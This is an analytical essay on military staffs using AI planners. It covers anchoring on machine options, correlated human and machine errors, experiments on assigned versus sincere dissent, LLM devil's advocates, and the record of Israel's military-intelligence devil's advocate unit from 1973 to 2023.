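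An army would notice this loss last, because each headquarters sees only its own plans. If every brigade uses the same planner, each may be pleased with its options while an enemy who has fought one brigade learns what to expect from the next.

In the water-contamination experiment, Zhi and colleagues counted the valid arguments in each essay that the AI had not already given its author. People who started alone produced about two more of these arguments when they had 30 minutes than when they had 10. For people who started with the AI, the extra time added only 0.28 arguments with early access and 0.07 with continuous access. However, the scoring counted only arguments on a list that researchers had drawn up beforehand, so an original argument missing from the list earned nothing in any group.

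Evidence on people and models coming up with ideas together is still fairly limited. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025) examined 61 studies and found that both the people and the model contributed ideas in only 15, while the model alone supplied them in the rest.

### Marine students and mission analysis

The closest military evidence comes from a classroom and has no control group. During the 2024–25 academic year, the Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a language model in four of its five planning exercises. In *Human-Machine Planning*, Chapa and Cantu (2025), a faculty member and a graduate, drew their lessons from student surveys and the vendor's usage data.

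Students used the model mostly early in planning, especially during mission analysis. The few who kept using it rated its later answers more highly, perhaps because they had learned how to ask. Students also used it more readily outside their own field. An Army artillery officer said he was much more eager to use it when the exercise made him a logistics or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, where many students worked in their own specialty, those who consulted the model often found that its answers repeated what they already knew.

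Chapa and Cantu see this as sensible, since a model helps a beginner more than an expert. It is also worrying for anyone who wants independent options, because the students relied on the machine most in the step where a staff sets its problem statement and assumptions, and on subjects where they were least able to spot a mistake.

Group work gave students some unintended protection, because they tended to turn to each other to settle questions and debate options, often instead of using the model. Chapa and Cantu treat this as an obstacle to adoption and want checkpoints at which teams must bring in AI output. They also recommend that planners compare their own analysis with the AI's, which they can do only if they have written one. Requiring teams to present their own written analysis before the AI's at these checkpoints would serve both purposes.

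*First Impressions* (2026) reports that, in the laboratory, AI summaries of product reviews moved people's ratings much more when they came before the customers' own reviews than after. The customers' reviews had the same influence in either position. These results suggest that reading order matters in mission analysis too, so an intelligence officer could read a handful of raw reports before opening the AI's summary of them.

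In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI advice declined to answer 35 per cent of the time, and people with it 1 per cent. When money depended on the answer, those rates were 39 and 7 per cent. In a running estimate, the entry "position of the enemy reserve unknown" is useful because it prompts the staff to send a drone to look. If the entry held a machine's guess instead, the staff might not request one.

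### A first answer makes the influence measurable

Planning first would show how much the machine had influenced a staff's plans, even if it did not improve them. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) explains the reason for asking participants to choose before they see a recommendation. If someone sees the recommendation first and agrees with it, nobody can tell whether it influenced them or they would have made the same choice anyway.

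*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures that depend on recording people's first answers. The switch fraction is how often people drop their own answer for the machine's. The weight of advice is the distance they move towards the machine's answer, divided by the distance between their first answer and the machine's.

In the river example, the machine put the enemy reserve ninety minutes from the bridge, and an officer who would have said forty minutes settled on seventy. If he had written down forty first, his weight of advice would be (70 − 40) ÷ (90 − 40) = 0.6, meaning that he moved three fifths of the way to the machine's estimate. If he had not, his answer would look like a healthy correction of twenty minutes to the machine's estimate. A chief of staff who collected these weights over a few exercises would learn which sections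 simply adopt the machine's numbers and which ignore them, and could check who had been right.

### When staff and machine miss the same danger

The case for a second opinion depends on the two parties missing different things. Suppose the staff working alone misses a given danger with probability p = 0.3, and the AI planner misses it with probability q = 0.2. If r is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss it is

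pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q)).

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The second is the extra overlap from failing on the same things. The square root, √(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8), is about 0.183. With r = 0, both miss 6 per cent of dangers. With r = 0.5, both miss 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.183, or about 15 per cent. The overlap can't exceed 20 per cent, because the machine misses only that many, and it reaches that limit when r is about 0.76.

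Out of 100 dangers, the machine misses 20. A staff whose misses are unrelated to the machine's catches 14 of those 20. An equally competent staff catches about 5 if its misses correlate with the machine's at r = 0.5, and none if the correlation is as high as possible.

Independence can therefore be worth more than careful planning. If planning first under a tight deadline made the staff miss half of all dangers, but its misses were unrelated to the machine's, the staff and the machine would both miss 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 per cent, compared with 15 per cent when a more careful staff's errors follow the machine's. The staff gains this advantage only if it holds on to what it noticed when it sees the machine's confident plan, and many of the people in the meal experiment did not. A hurried staff will also raise more false alarms.

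Planning first lowers r by removing one cause of shared misses, which is that people copy or adjust the machine's answer. It doesn't remove another cause, which is that staff and machine start from the same information. Suppose the shared intelligence picture leaves out 10 of the 100 dangers, so both miss those 10. Of the other 90, the staff misses 20 and the machine 10, which keeps their overall miss rates at 30 and 20 per cent. If the staff plans before seeing any of the machine's options, and its misses among the 90 are unrelated to the machine's, about 2 of them overlap (90 × 20/90 × 10/90). Staff and machine then share about 12 misses, twice the 6 expected if all their misses were independent, and r is about 0.34.

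The same pattern appears in real X-ray data. Fogliato and colleagues separately analysed findings on which they expected experts to agree. Radiologists who answered first got 6 per cent of diagnoses wrong when the AI was right and 34 per cent wrong when the AI was wrong. For those who saw the AI's answer at once, the figures were 4 and 38 per cent. Answering first weakened the link between human and machine errors, but most of it remained, presumably because an image that misleads the AI can mislead people too. Some of the AI's apparent errors may also be mistakes in the reference diagnoses, which came from a majority vote of earlier experts.

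Unlike the radiologists, a staff can get another image. In the example, if officers reading unsorted reports recovered five of the ten missing dangers, the number missed by both the officers and the machine would fall from about 12 to about 7. That reduction is the practical difference between the lower grades of independence and the highest.

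## Assigned dissent, human and machine: the experiments

A staff that writes down its own option before seeing the AI's is less likely to lose it, but someone still has to argue for that option once the AI has produced three polished plans. Organisations have long tried to ensure this by assigning someone to disagree. In most laboratory exercises, groups that argue by a set procedure write better plans than groups that talk until they agree. But a dissenter who seems sincere improves a group's thinking more than one playing a role, and a second AI is at best a partial substitute for either.

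### Two ways to organise an argument

Researchers have mostly compared two procedures, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. In devil's advocacy, part of a group writes a plan and another part attacks its assumptions, evidence and logic, without having to propose an alternative. The planners revise the plan until the critics have no serious objections left. In dialectical inquiry, the critics must build a second plan on opposite assumptions.

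Mason (1969), in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, proposed dialectical inquiry for companies. He thought that a planning technique should bring a plan's assumptions into the open and suggest better ones, and that existing techniques often failed to do so. He tried the method on the strategic plan of a firm called RMK Abrasives. In outline it has four steps:

1. One group writes a plan and lists the assumptions it depends on.
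2. A second group reverses the most important assumptions and uses the same information to build the plan that would then make sense.
3. The two groups debate their plans in front of the people who will decide.
4. The groups pool the main assumptions from the debate and drop the unacceptable ones. Where two assumptions compete, they reword them until both sides agree or, as the guide *Dialectical Approach* suggests, devise a simple test to decide between them. Then they write a new plan together.

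In the river example, the AI planner's bridge attack assumes that the enemy will leave the bridge standing and that the bridging company can't arrive before the third day. A second group that has to assume the opposite must plan for a demolished bridge and engineers who arrive tomorrow night. It would probably plan to cross at the bend in the river. A call to the engineers about their trucks and a drone flight to look for explosives on the bridge would help settle which assumptions are right.

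Cosier suggested that a devil's advocate might give groups the benefits of examining assumptions without specifying an alternative. That may be true if the aim is a sounder plan. But a commander who worries about how the AI has framed the problem wants an alternative, and only dialectical inquiry requires the critics to produce one. Even then, the second group can reverse only the listed assumptions. The draft gives "seize the highway bridge intact" as the problem statement, so a group working through the list of assumptions would not question it.

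### Better plans, unhappier groups

The first trials took place in companies. *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems* reports generally positive reactions to dialectical inquiry in these trials, but no proof that it led to better plans. Controlled experiments followed. In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had small groups analyse a business case using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy, or consensus, which meant talking until they agreed. Judges rated the groups' assumptions and plans. The dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy groups did better than the consensus groups but were less satisfied.

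Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, obtained much the same result with middle managers involved in strategic planning. Members of the arguing groups said they had re-examined their own assumptions more, but they were less willing to accept their group's decision. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy did equally well. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, offer an explanation. The arguing groups produced significantly better recommendations than their average member, but the consensus groups did not, so they had gained little by meeting.

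Lower acceptance matters less in an army, where subordinates carry out the order anyway. But officers who dislike a plan may put less thought into adapting it when it starts to fail.

Chanin and Simko's (1991) replication, *The Boundaries Extended*, replaced the written case with a computerised business game, played by sixteen groups of students and eight of managers. Groups using dialectical inquiry invested more in factories and research, which Chanin and Simko took as a sign of better long-term planning. These groups were also more satisfied than the consensus groups, the opposite of the 1986 result. Each method had only two groups of managers, and investing more doesn't necessarily mean doing better in the game. But Chanin and Simko fairly object that judges in the case studies graded plans on paper and nobody found out whether they would have worked, a weakness the Nellis viability ratings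 share.

Fjermestad's *Structured Conflict Approaches Used in Strategic Decision Making* reviews 52 studies from the fifty years after Mason's paper. The field studies support dialectical inquiry, while the experiments favour devil's advocacy, as Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory work did. Fjermestad notes that leaders were present in the field studies but not in the experiments. A military staff has a commander who can end the argument at any time, so the experiments leave out the person whose reaction matters most.

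In some experiments, decision makers work from analyses and proposals that staff experts have already prepared. This condition, which researchers call the expert approach, resembles a commander using an AI planner. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, say that past research found both methods better than the expert approach. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* calls the earlier results conflicting. A commander would still do well to have someone challenge a finished proposal before accepting it, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

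### Whether the dissenter has to mean it

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, suspected that people see an assigned objection as a performance. She describes her two experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). In the first, which she began in 1998, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation, and everyone started with a low figure. They didn't know that the experimenters had written all the messages they received, apparently from one another.

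In some groups nobody dissented. In others, one member appeared to argue for high compensation, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, and her arguments were the same in both cases. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had produced more thoughts defending their original view, the opposite of the technique's purpose.

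In the second experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group didn't know the first advocate's own opinion, knew that the second privately agreed with the majority, and knew that the third believed the position she was assigned to argue. After eight rounds discussing a management problem, each participant proposed as many solutions as possible. Only the sincere dissenter led people to find more solutions, and more creative ones. The advocate who believed her own argument did no better than the other two, so the assignment alone seems to have removed the benefit of dissent.

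The "sincere" dissenter was an accomplice of the experimenters, typing from the same script as the assigned one. The groups therefore differed only in what they believed about her, which makes the result easier to interpret but also more surprising. Nemeth suggests that people discuss things differently with somebody who is playing a role, since they can't persuade her to change her mind. But Nemeth's participants were typing to strangers, and officers who have worked together for a year usually know whether the intelligence officer believes her own objection, whatever role she has. The experiments also counted the thoughts and solutions people produced, and a staff with two hours left may not want more solutions.

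Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) got a similar result with genuine disagreement, using three-person groups formed from 201 employees and managers. In some groups all three members favoured the same option beforehand, and in others they were split. Some groups of each type also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour, and genuine disagreement did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did. The effect depended partly on confidence, presumably because people become less sure of a choice when a colleague has made a different one.

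A devil's advocate may still help where real disagreement exists. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2008) had groups of three divide money between two alternatives over several decisions and watched whether they kept backing a losing one. Groups did this less when their members had different preferences and they also used a devil's advocate. This result is in tension with Nemeth's finding that the role itself spoils sincere dissent. The findings may differ because these participants could talk freely with people who really disagreed, instead of reading a script.

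A chief of staff should therefore look for existing disagreement before assigning anyone to dissent. If each planner sketches a concept before seeing the machine's options, the officer whose sketch crosses the river at the bend already disagrees with the machine. Giving her ten minutes with the commander would probably do more good than appointing a colleague as devil's advocate. Planning first would keep the machine's options from influencing her idea and produce a dissenter who believes in it.

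### Multiple advocacy and the price of dissent

*The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (George, 1972) proposed a system built on officials who already disagree. The president would make sure that advocates covered the range of interesting options. He would also even out the resources they needed to argue well and correct breakdowns in the process before they harmed his choice. The national security adviser would run the system as its neutral custodian, so he should not also advise the president on policy, defend existing policy in public, protect the president's personal power or carry out decisions already taken.

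George counts access to the president, responsibility for carrying out a policy, and allies outside the executive branch among the resources. On a staff with an AI planner, the machine's plans come with maps, timings and loss estimates, while a captain's rival plan may be a pencil sketch. Equal resources would mean letting her use the software to check fuel and draw the map after she has settled on her idea. Equal access would mean she briefs the commander herself, because a section chief who prefers the machine's plan may leave hers out. George's rule for the custodian suggests that whoever championed the AI planner shouldn't run the comparison.

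Equal resources also include good analysis. In 1954, American leaders debated whether to intervene at Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces were besieging a French garrison. General Ridgway opposed intervention and prepared a detailed study supporting his view, but he seems to have submitted it only after President Eisenhower had decided against intervening. George considers the debate unusually vigorous but thinks no participant had an adequate analytical basis for his statements. A staff could likewise argue vigorously about the bridge without consulting the engineers.

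On the Vietnam decisions, George cites James Thomson's account of how the government "domesticated" its devil's advocates, who could object but changed little. In February 1965, Vice-President Humphrey reportedly made a last attempt to stop the bombing of North Vietnam. By one account, the White House received his views coldly and kept him out of its inner councils for some months, until he decided to "get back on the team". The two cases suggest that leaders tolerate assigned dissenters because they can ignore them, and punish sincere ones because they can't. But both cases come from memoirs and journalism about one war, so they don't show how often this happens.

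Multiple advocacy also fails to produce multiple options when advisers hold similar views. Moens found this in *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, which tested the strategy on four decisions from President Carter's first two years, including those on normal relations with China and the fall of the Shah of Iran. In such cases, he argues, the custodian should join the debate to widen it, despite George's rule. He also argues that a president should pick advisers who differ, but a commander seldom picks his staff.

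Destler (1972), in *Comment*, objected that George defined the custodian's role carefully but paid very little attention to how the custodian would get the leverage to perform it. The devil's advocate unit in Israeli military intelligence and the US Army's red team school later tried to give dissenters a permanent place.

### A language model as devil's advocate

An AI tool could supply an objection when every officer agrees, and experimenters have begun to put language models in this role. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) added one to groups with senior and junior members. One junior member said they were no longer the only person with a different opinion. Participants described its effect on the groups' decisions as subtle, and another junior doubted that it was worth the effort "if the outcome is the same this way or that". The paper's untested hypothesis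 is that moderate challenge improves decisions and keeps people using the tool, while too much overloads them and spoils the group's mood.

Helping junior members speak up may matter more than the objections themselves. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a single challenge to a majority frees other people to think, even when the challenger is wrong. If that also holds for machines, a poor objection from one could make it easier for a lieutenant to raise a good one. But Nemeth was talking about people who believe what they say. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) addresses the same problem with two kinds of help for an outnumbered member, counterargument and mediation.

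How a model dissents depends on the instructions researchers give it. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) prints its instructions for a model assisting groups that were choosing between job applicants. The model had to identify the group's current favourite, pick a rival from the other applicants and give strong reasons for that rival in no more than 75 words. The researchers told it not to invent facts, suggest which qualities mattered more or reveal what type of intervention it was making.

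These rules make sense for an experiment but would suit a headquarters poorly. The model waits until a consensus exists, by which time the machine's framing may already have influenced the staff. It chooses the alternative it defends from a list, so it would defend the northern approach against the attack through the town but never propose the bend. It also can't question the weights, although a change in the criteria reversed the recommendation in the river example. Hiding the type of intervention, as the researchers did, may make an objection more persuasive, given Nemeth's results, but a commander needs to know whether he is reading an assessment or an argument that somebody ordered.

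The practical case for machine dissent is still strong. A model can write ten objections at any hour, takes very few resources compared with a parallel cell, and has no career at risk when it contradicts a general. The brigade at Fort Polk already used one to write awkward questions. A plans cell of nine officers could do this every day, but could seldom spare two people to build an opposing plan.

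But a commander can also ignore the model without social consequences. If he overrules a colonel who believes the plan will fail, he has to face the colonel the next morning and perhaps explain the decision after the battle. One remedy would be for an officer to read the machine's objections and present any he finds convincing as his own view. The machine would then help to find the objections, and the commander would hear them from somebody who believes them. If the officer finds none of them convincing, he should say so rather than pretend to agree with them.

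The staff can show the model its plan to get criticism of the details. The staff should ask for alternatives to the main idea in a separate session that doesn't include the plan, because the AI in the trial with doctors tended to copy their diagnoses.

### When two models make the same mistake

A separate session with the same model may have the same blind spots, so a staff might turn to a model from another company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much such models' mistakes differ. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another leaderboard, run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

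When two models both missed a question on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choice would have produced a match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, the models matched 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their makers and designs differed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on nearly every question that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

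Suppose an AI planner gets 20 questions wrong, and a second model, working separately, also gets 12 of those wrong. If each question had three wrong answers and the models' errors matched only by chance, the two would give the same wrong answer about 4 times. At the Helm rate, they would do so about 7 times, and the staff would see the systems disagree on 13 of the 20 errors instead of 16. The second model would still be worth running, but on the other 7 errors the staff would see the two systems agree and would probably stop checking.

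The 12 is invented, and it matters more than the 60 per cent. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The overlap between a staff and its AI planner, as described by the joint-miss formula, depends on how often both are wrong. A commander choosing a second model would want both numbers for his own kind of problem. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. If more accurate models still share more errors, the two best models today may be a worse pair than the best one and a slightly weaker one of a different design.

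Using the second model to judge the first model's answers creates a further difficulty. Kim and colleagues found that each judge model underrated models more accurate than itself and overrated less accurate ones. The overrating occurred because the judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. If a headquarters used an older model to check a newer planner's courses of action, the older model could object to good advice and approve errors that both models make. The headquarters should have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts before relying on them.

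The hiring simulation in the same paper comes closer to the problem of missing options. Twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of a set of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent (0.75 to the twentieth power) would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 per cent received none. Some of those applicants may have suited the job badly, so shared error may not explain the whole difference. But if a headquarters asks several models to shortlist its options, they might all leave out an unusual plan for the same reason.

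Leaderboards give only weak evidence of how similar the models' plans would be, because planning has no fixed list of answers. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett on creative tasks, which found that language models' responses resemble one another much more than people's responses do. They also cite a study of computer code in which a model's output varied little even after researchers changed its settings and prompts. An officer who keeps asking the same planner for a different plan may therefore keep getting similar ones.

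### Arguing against the clock

Dissent takes time, and that is usually the first reason for dropping it. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex, unstructured planning task. Groups using devil's advocacy came up with better assumptions but took longer to produce a plan than groups using dialectical inquiry. Building a second plan can therefore be faster than only criticizing the first, perhaps because critics with no plan of their own can keep finding faults indefinitely. Schweiger and colleagues found in 1989 that practice improved decisions and shortened the time groups needed. Both findings support rehearsing one method in exercises before using it in war, although neither study tested a military staff facing an imminent attack.

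George thought that crises strain multiple advocacy most when leaders most need it. He cites crisis simulations by Robinson, Hermann and Hermann in which decision makers looked for and considered fewer alternatives. Earlier experiments, however, had found that moderate stress encouraged more search than no stress or intense stress. An AI planner that saves a staff several hours might reduce stress enough for its members to argue, provided the commander doesn't use those hours to attack earlier.

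A division with two days could run dialectical inquiry with two small teams. With one day, the commander could hear from an officer who had sketched a different plan. With one hour, the staff may only have time to ask a second model, in a fresh session, which assumption would ruin the plan if false, and to send somebody to check it, as with the bridge in the river example. Nobody has published a comparison of these three methods under a deadline. That would require the same staffs to plan similar missions with each method, against an opponent free to take actions such as destroying the bridge.

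## Israel's devil's advocate unit, 1973 to 2023

Israeli military intelligence has had a department assigned to dissent since the aftermath of the October 1973 war, whereas assigned dissenters in laboratory studies play the role for an hour or so. In September 2023, the head of the department reportedly warned four times that Hamas, the armed Islamist group that ruled Gaza, would soon start a confrontation with Israel. On 7 October, Hamas attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and abducted 251. The department had apparently been right when nearly everyone around it disagreed, but there is no public evidence that it changed any decision.

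### Dissent that never reached the ministers

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise on 6 October 1973, although Israeli intelligence had excellent sources on both. Bar-Joseph (2025), in *Between Two Failures*, a Hebrew comparison of 1973 and 2023, traces the mistake to a fixed belief that Israelis call "the conception". Analysts believed that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal until it had the long-range aircraft to overcome Israel's air superiority. In October 1972, President Sadat told his commanders that he would go to war without waiting for more weapons. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, learned of this, but the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, and his senior analyst on Egypt, Yona Bandman, still thought that Egypt would wait.

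Several branch heads in the research division, which writes military intelligence's assessments, disagreed and thought the signs pointed to war. So did Albert Sudai, a section head in Bandman's own branch, who spent the last week before the war trying to convince people. But Zeira told the ministers who decided policy that war was not coming. He left out the disagreement, and the ministers didn't hear from the analysts who dissented.

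The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry into the war, concluded that one body should no longer have the only opinion. In *The Perfect Storm* (2025, also in Hebrew), Kuperwasser, a retired brigadier general who once headed the research division, describes four safeguards that followed the war and what had become of them fifty years later.

| Safeguard | Purpose | State by October 2023, according to Kuperwasser |
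|---|---|---|
| Control department | Check the quality of research and argue the opposite of the research division's view, mainly about war | Carried less weight, and readers paid it less attention |
| Assessments by other bodies | Give leaders more than one opinion | At least five bodies covered Gaza, with similar information and methods, and all misjudged Hamas |
| "Other opinion" paper | Oblige anyone who disagrees to tell the whole organisation | Analysts hardly ever used it, and nobody issued one before the attack |
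| Warning signs and a daily warning meeting | Force a warning when the enemy takes certain steps, even if they have another explanation | Out of use for a long time |

The five bodies were separate, but they worked from much the same reports, so they were likely to miss the same things. Kuperwasser thinks only one of them concentrated on threats along the border.

### The department and its decline

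Israelis call the control department Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite seems right". American intelligence agencies also tried to set up a devil's advocacy programme after the 1973 war, as Marchio recounts in *Analytical Tradecraft* (2023), but the Israeli department is the better-known example.

The devil's advocate department had modest authority. In *The Devil's Advocate*, a Hebrew history of the department, Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza (2023) thank two colonels, a lieutenant colonel and a major among its former heads and staff. A brigadier general headed the research division in 2023, so officers of these ranks would normally have been arguing with a superior. The department also belonged to military intelligence, whose head had kept the disagreement from ministers in 1973. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* (2024), a review of the history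 by an Israeli research institute, reports that the department worked best when the head of military intelligence trusted the person running it, so its effectiveness depended partly on the goodwill of the official it might most need to contradict.

The history also describes how the department's founding idea, to shock and unsettle the analysts, damages its relations with them over time. Resentful analysts may stop including the department in their discussions, and it then misses details and looks unprofessional. Sternberg and colleagues recommend a middle course between confrontation and dialogue. The department also often found assessments hard to challenge, because analysts mixed several arguments together or stated them too vaguely.

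It is hard to tell whether the department ever changed an assessment. Former senior members describe four cases in the history: Israel's withdrawal from Lebanon in 2000, the appearance of a C-802 cruise missile in the hands of the Lebanese group Hezbollah in 2006, the discovery of a Syrian nuclear reactor, and the Arab Spring. The review does not credit the department with changing an assessment in any of them, and it describes the missile and the Arab Spring as surprises. Sternberg and colleagues argue that success means encouraging competition between interpretations, whether or not the department is right. By that standard, a department could succeed for decades while nobody acted on its work. They also treat the department's survival as a sign of success, but organisations often keep offices they ignore.

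Kuperwasser gives the clearest account of the department's decline. He says that readers discounted its work mainly because they knew it did not necessarily hold the view it argued, and that military intelligence had also lost interest in the subject the department was created for. The review adds that Tamir Hayman, who led military intelligence from 2018 to 2021, decided to make the department a civilian body. It is unclear what this changed, since a press account still calls its head in 2023 an officer. The review gives no headcount, but it says the department's resources did not keep pace with the volume of material that the rest of military intelligence produced. According to Sternberg and colleagues, those sceptical of the department included heads of the intelligence research bodies.

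### Four warnings in a week

The only detailed account of the 2023 warnings comes from the man who gave them. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* (IDF stands for Israel Defense Forces) relays a television report that quotes his letter of 3 December, written eight weeks after the attack. He lists four occasions:

- 21 September: a written note to decision-makers in the army and the government.
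- 26 September: a second note to the same readers.
- 26 September: a speech at military intelligence's annual strategic assessment session.
- 27 September: a presentation at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence.

He argued against the assessment that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. He thought Hamas would "soon launch a confrontation" because the strategic situation was turning against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery.

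In the published account, he names no day, place or method of attack. His argument doesn't imply a ground invasion, and a reader who believed him might have expected rockets, as in earlier rounds of fighting. He also doesn't mention the invasion plan codenamed "Jericho Wall", which Israeli intelligence had obtained in versions dating from 2018 and 2022, or the large exercise on 12 September in which Hamas rehearsed the operation.

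A non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, had also noticed Hamas's exercises and had warned for months about what they might mean. Kuperwasser says that her warnings went to a small circle and never reached senior levels. The September notes by the department's head reached many readers and gave a motive for an attack, but they did not cite her evidence of how Hamas would carry it out. With that evidence, they would have been much harder to dismiss as a debating exercise.

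About two weeks before the attack, Major General Yaron Finkelman, who led the army's Southern Command, asked military intelligence to re-examine its assessment of Hamas. This was the devil's advocate department's job, but military intelligence gave it to the head of the Palestinian section in the research division, which had produced the assessment. He found no reason to change it. Kuperwasser does not link Finkelman's request to the department's notes, though the dates are close.

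The officer's letter should be read with some caution because he wrote it when nearly everyone in Israeli intelligence would have liked to have foreseen the attack. But he claimed to have sent two notes to many powerful people, any of whom could have exposed a false claim. It is more puzzling that Kuperwasser, writing in 2025, did not know whether the department had dissented about Hamas. Bar-Joseph wrote the same year that only a few low-level people were known to have challenged the assessment. If the officer's account is true, two specialists on this failure either missed his warnings or did not count them as dissent.

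### What the inquiries found

The army's first inquiry reported in February 2025. Its main finding, according to NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), was that the army wrongly assumed Hamas was neither interested in a large war nor preparing for one. Bar-Joseph quotes a further finding that the research culture lacked criticism, doubt and argument. This suggests that the devil's advocate unit's habits had not spread far in fifty years.

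A committee of experts then reviewed the army's investigations and reported in November 2025 that several army units had held high-quality intelligence, and that "despite the warning" the army had not raised its readiness, according to TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'*. Bar-Joseph disagrees in part. He sees 1973 as almost entirely a failure of judgement, and 2023 as basically a failure of collection, because nobody obtained firm information that Hamas had decided to carry out its plan. If he is right, the department could only reason about Hamas's intentions, but if the committee is right, the department could have pointed to evidence, provided somebody had shown it to them.

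Major General Roni Numa is investigating how the army handled the Jericho Wall plan. On the third anniversary of the attack, Israel was still waiting for a state commission of inquiry (Helm, 2026, *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*). Any explanation of the silence is partly a guess until investigators ask the recipients of the two notes what they did with them.

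### Too weak, too predictable or too vague?

The department may have been too weak, but more senior officers and a larger staff would probably not have been enough. It was small, and military intelligence gave Finkelman's re-check to somebody else. But its notes reportedly reached the country's most senior readers, and people with far more power did no better in 2023. Between March and July, military intelligence sent the prime minister four letters, two of them from the head of the research division, warning that Israel's internal political conflict was weakening its deterrence. According to Israel National News' *Terrorists invade Israel on October 7th, 2023*, the expert committee found that the army did not adjust its readiness or deployment after such warnings. The comparison is not exact because, as Kuperwasser points out, the letters did not include Gaza among the likely fronts.

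Kuperwasser's own explanation, that readers had learned to discount the department, has a logic that a small calculation shows. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of an attack this autumn. If the department always argues the opposite of the research division, it would have written the same note whether or not an attack was coming, and the minister should stay at 5 per cent. Now suppose the note comes from an analyst who writes one in 60 per cent of cases when an attack is coming and in 10 per cent when it is not. The chance of an attack rises to

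(0.05 × 0.6) ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.24.

It is therefore reasonable to ignore the bare conclusion of someone whose job is to disagree, but not his reasons, which anybody can check. The experiments on assigned dissent suggested that people stop listening to a dissenter who is playing a role. Here the officer described the warning as his own thesis, but his readers had no easy way to know that. A department's objections would carry more weight if it sometimes reported that it had looked for the opposite case and had not found one.

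Many of the department's readers had also committed themselves to a view. Aharon Haliva, the head of military intelligence, had said publicly in September 2022 that Gaza would stay quiet for at least five years. He had also supported the publication of the department's history, so he evidently valued the department, though he did not take its advice this time.

The warnings may have been too general to act on. Suppose, for illustration, that each day of raised alert on the Gaza border does 1 unit of harm, and that an attack does 300 units more harm if the army is unprepared. A minister who is persuaded by a warning and puts the chance of attack at 24 per cent should accept up to 0.24 × 300 = 72 units of harm from an alert, and one who is unpersuaded and stays at 5 per cent should accept up to 15. A warning of an attack "soon" might mean any time in the next hundred days. An alert that long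 would do 100 units of harm, so neither minister should order it. If the warning named a three-day period, the alert would do 3 units of harm and both should order it.

Another possible response, besides an alert, was to collect more intelligence. Suppose a week of extra collection costs 5 units and has an even chance of exposing the preparations. That is worth 36 units to the first minister and 7.5 to the second, so both should order it. Kuperwasser writes that military intelligence never built a detailed collection plan around the signs of an approaching attack. Even if a warning is too vague to justify keeping an army on alert for months, its vagueness is a poor reason not to collect more intelligence.

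Leaders can also prepare for an attack without a forecast that one is coming. On 24 September 1973, Moshe Dayan, then defence minister, heard that the Syrian army had reinforced its positions opposite Israeli villages on the Golan Heights. Intelligence still thought war unlikely, but Dayan said that losing two or three villages would be a catastrophe without precedent, and the army began to reinforce at once. When war came, it had 188 tanks there instead of the usual 77. Dayan had compared the fronts by asking where there was an enemy, where there were villages, and where an obstacle stood between them. He was responding to a visible Syrian build-up, and Hamas made none on that scale before its attack in 2023. But villages lay close to the Gaza fence, and Hamas regularly practised capturing them.

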